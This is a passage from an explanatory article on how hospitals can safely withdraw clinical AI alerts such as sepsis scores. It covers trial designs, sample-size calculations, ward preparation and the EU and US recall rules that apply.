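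That argument would be strong if the score were known to save lives, but trials of sepsis alerts have produced conflicting results. Researchers have also repeatedly used silent alerts as a comparison, in SCREEN for sepsis and in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* for drugs that can damage the kidneys. In the earlier kidney trial, patients at the non-teaching hospitals may have been safer in the silent group. When nobody knows whether an alert helps, withholding it from some patients at random seems no less ethical than giving it to all of them.

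Hold-out sets have the same problem as trials that silence an alert for some patients on a ward. If staff have come to depend on the alert, the hold-out patients show M_off instead of the M_never that the developers wanted. Holding out whole hospitals that have never had the alert would avoid this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of how predictions alter outcomes, describes ways to monitor a model using records it has already influenced, for use when a hold-out set is impractical.

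### Why one hospital's pause rarely gives an answer

A hospital could instead pause the alert for everyone. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that this gives unbiased data on a model's accuracy, but the hospital may have to furlough the team that responds to predictions or find it other work. They prefer a randomised trial, and show how to reweight the treated patients' records so that researchers can use both groups to judge the model.

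A pause also involves too few patients to measure deaths. In the invented hospital from earlier, 9% of patients die with the alert and 10% without it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

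Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

n = 7.84 × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.90] / 0.01²

n = 7.84 × 0.1719 / 0.0001 ≈ 13,500

The comparison would need 27,000 patients in total, half of them treated with the alert off. Michigan's validation study recorded about 243 cases of sepsis a month. At that rate, the alert would have to stay off for more than four and a half years, by which time treatment and staffing would have changed too. A three-month pause would cover about 730 patients. Comparing them with an equal number from before the pause could detect a rise in the death rate from 9% to roughly 13.6%, but could easily miss a smaller one. So if deaths don't rise significantly during a pause, that is weak evidence that the alert was useless.

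Detecting smaller effects takes far more patients. A rise from 9% to 9.5% would require about 53,000 per group. Harm from dependence on the alert may be only part of the total loss, so it may be this hard to detect.

The formula also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients on the same ward share nurses and tend to have similar illnesses. If researchers randomly assign whole wards to keep or lose the alert, they must multiply the sample size by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 300 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, the multiplier is about four, so each group would need 54,000 patients.

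*Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues, 2026) estimates intra-cluster correlations (ρ) between 0.008 and 0.022 in intensive care. It calculates that a 22-month trial with 81,400 patients in 50 units could detect a fall in mortality from 10.3% to 9.2%. The simple formula would give a sample size of about 23,000 patients.

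Changes in care are much easier to detect than changes in mortality. About 350 patients per group would be enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of patients with sepsis who get antibiotics within three hours, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Slower treatment doesn't necessarily mean more deaths, and some of the antibiotics may have been unnecessary. But a large delay would be a good reason to investigate further or restore the alert.

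### Switching off ward by ward

The best model for a staged withdrawal comes from a different hospital service. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) covers 12 wards at two Melbourne hospitals that offered physiotherapy, social work and similar services at weekends. Nobody knew whether these services helped. The researchers removed them from one ward after another, month by month and in random order, then brought back a redesigned service in the same gradual way.

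Hospital managers set limits in advance on how much worse patients could do before the researchers would no longer consider removal safe. These included an average of one extra day in hospital, and two extra patients per 100 with an adverse event such as a fall or death. Managers also agreed on rules for stopping the trial. Staff could override the removal for individual patients who met preset criteria, and did so 28 times across the two trials, mostly so a physiotherapist could assess someone after a fall.

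In the first trial, patients stayed 1.3 days longer without the service (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.8), so removal might have exceeded the one-day limit. When the researchers excluded each ward's first month after removal, the difference shrank to 0.3 days (0.01 to 0.60), within the limit. Perhaps staff needed a month to adapt, as they would if depending on the service had caused temporary harm. That analysis also ended earlier in the year, so adaptation may not explain the whole drop. A hospital should report both figures, because harm to patients in the first month also matters.

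A limit of two adverse events per 100 would be far too loose for deaths from sepsis, because in the invented hospital it would allow 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

A sepsis alert trial could reverse SCREEN's design, starting with visible alerts on all 45 wards and silencing them on five more wards every two months, in random order. The software would keep scoring every patient, so researchers could identify the same kinds of patients whether alerts were visible or silent. A hospital's record system can handle the random assignment, as *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes for quick randomised tests of alert designs.

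The main outcome should be deaths among all admitted patients, since removing an alert can change who gets a sepsis diagnosis. Researchers could also track:

- the time from a high silent score to antibiotics, cultures and a lactate test
- how often nurses record vital signs and work out an early warning score
- transfers to intensive care and emergency calls
- antibiotic use and *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which might improve
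- how long other patients wait for a nurse.

A stopping rule based only on deaths would be slow to detect harm. SCREEN's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), assumed about 145 patients per ward in each two-month period and a death rate of 3.13%. At that rate, five wards would have about 23 deaths in two months, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 14 to 32. A committee that waited for 33 deaths would not act until deaths had risen by about 45%. It should therefore also be able to stop the withdrawal if treatment slows by an agreed amount, or if a review of individual deaths finds that staff missed obvious sepsis. SCREEN planned no interim analysis, but a removal trial needs one after each group of wards. These analyses should check different types of hospital separately, as the kidney alert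 researchers now do.

If the software keeps scoring patients silently after the alert is withdrawn, it may record that a patient is in danger while nobody at the bedside knows. One compromise is to have a nurse outside the ward step in if a score stays very high for several hours without treatment. This would make removal safer but would hide some of the harm the trial is trying to measure.

To measure dependence harm as well, researchers would need similar wards that had never had the alert. They could learn something more practical by randomly choosing half the wards to restart manual screening before they lose the alert. If those wards did better than the others, other hospitals would know that preparing was worth the effort.

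In *Decommissioning care* (2017), a commentary on the Melbourne trials, Sheikh argues that promising to bring a service back can ease objections to removing it. But such a promise, like any temporary pause, gives staff less reason to rebuild their old checks.

### Preparing the ward

Any hospital can prepare before it switches an alert off, even though few can run a trial this large. Most of the advice below is judgement, because researchers have mostly studied what happens after removal rather than how to make removal safer. If an alert is clearly causing serious harm, the hospital should switch it off at once and start manual checks the same day. In other cases, hospitals usually have time to prepare.

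Staff need to know when and why an alert is being withdrawn, and what to do instead. A notice in the patient's record, where the alert used to appear, would reach night staff and temporary nurses who missed the email. Aircraft mechanics label out-of-service equipment in a similar way. Staff can't compensate for a loss they don't know about, and the Boston reminders were missing for years without anyone noticing. But if the fall in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors was real, knowing that a tool is off may not be enough.

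Manual checks should restart before the alert is switched off. Two weeks of overlap would show whether nurses find the same patients as the software. No study has tested this for sepsis, though the hospitals in Rochester had good results when they changed the routine while removing an alert. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* reports that the alert had launched in a hurry during the pandemic, with no plan for retiring it. When the software team first proposed dropping it, infection control staff objected, so the two groups agreed on what the hospital still needed. Before the project, staff ordered precautions an average of 19.7 minutes after the COVID-19 test; after the change, they ordered them an average of 1.3 minutes before it.

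Staff need time for the checks. If a ward has 30 patients and nurses take a minute to work out each patient's early warning score every four hours, that is three hours of work a day. Some of it may come from time that nurses used to spend on false alarms. If the hospital had a team answering the alerts, it could reassign that team to screening. In Melbourne, ward managers decided before the trial which weekend tasks could move to Friday or Monday and which could be taken over by other staff. The trial did not test whether this planning helped.

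Of these steps, practice without the tool has the least evidence. A ward could hide the scores from staff for one shift while a senior nurse watches the scores and steps in if someone misses a sick patient. This would show managers how well staff cope without the tool before patients depend on their doing so. It is unclear whether occasional practice preserves a skill, since the Japanese and Polish colonoscopy studies suggest different answers.

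The hospital should also name its fallback and the person who can activate it. If it is retiring an alert as useless, the fallback could be to switch it back on. If the alert was unsafe, the hospital needs a different fallback, such as a score calculated on paper or a team that visits high-risk patients. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), a framework for heart-related AI, recommends a named clinical owner and a log of every version and change. Its advice is conceptual, but with such a log the Boston team would not have had to search through backup tapes.

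Follow-up should be weekly at first, because the Melbourne results changed when the researchers left out the first month. It should continue for at least a year, because the effects of the PSA and pain alerts outlasted the alerts by at least that long. Keeping the model in silent mode makes follow-up much easier if someone still maintains it.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawing a system as stopping it from reaching the market through the supply chain. Getting a system back from customers who already have it, or disabling it for them, is a recall. Switching off a hospital's sepsis alert would therefore usually be a recall rather than a withdrawal.

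Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the organisations that use it. If the system endangers health or safety, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think a system endangers health or safety must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. Neither article covers how to protect patients once the system is no longer in use.

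These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. But the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall a device that breaks its rules. Hospitals that build their own devices can be exempt from some of the regulation's requirements, but they must still review how the devices perform and fix problems. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, a framework for such hospitals, includes decommissioning in the same step as deployment and monitoring.

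In the United States, a medical device recall can be a correction or a removal, so a software patch can count. Companies usually start recalls themselves, and they must report a recall to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days if they started it to reduce a risk to health. The FDA then evaluates the health hazard, considering whether anyone has been hurt, who is most at risk, and how likely and serious the harm is. It uses the result to assign the recall to one of three classes, with Class I the most serious. The factors that the regulation lists for this evaluation do not include harm from losing the product.

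Dependence does matter when the FDA orders a recall. By law, the agency can't order a device out of hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be a greater health risk than leaving it in use. Its regulations make an exception if the hospital can immediately replace the device with an equivalent one. This comparison of risks is close to the one in the timing model, but the rule applies only to software that the FDA regulates as a device, and many hospital alerts have run without FDA clearance.

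Recent guidance recommends more planning than these laws require. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (2026), written for public health agencies, recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a suspension, and planning how to retire a system, keep its data and tell the people affected. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA and its European counterpart for focusing their guidance mostly on monitoring predictive performance, which could lead a hospital to keep a harmful model or drop a helpful one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from routine care on how to govern clinical AI after launch. A hospital that carefully tracked its alert's removal and published the results would add to a very small literature, even if it had too few patients to determine the effect on deaths.
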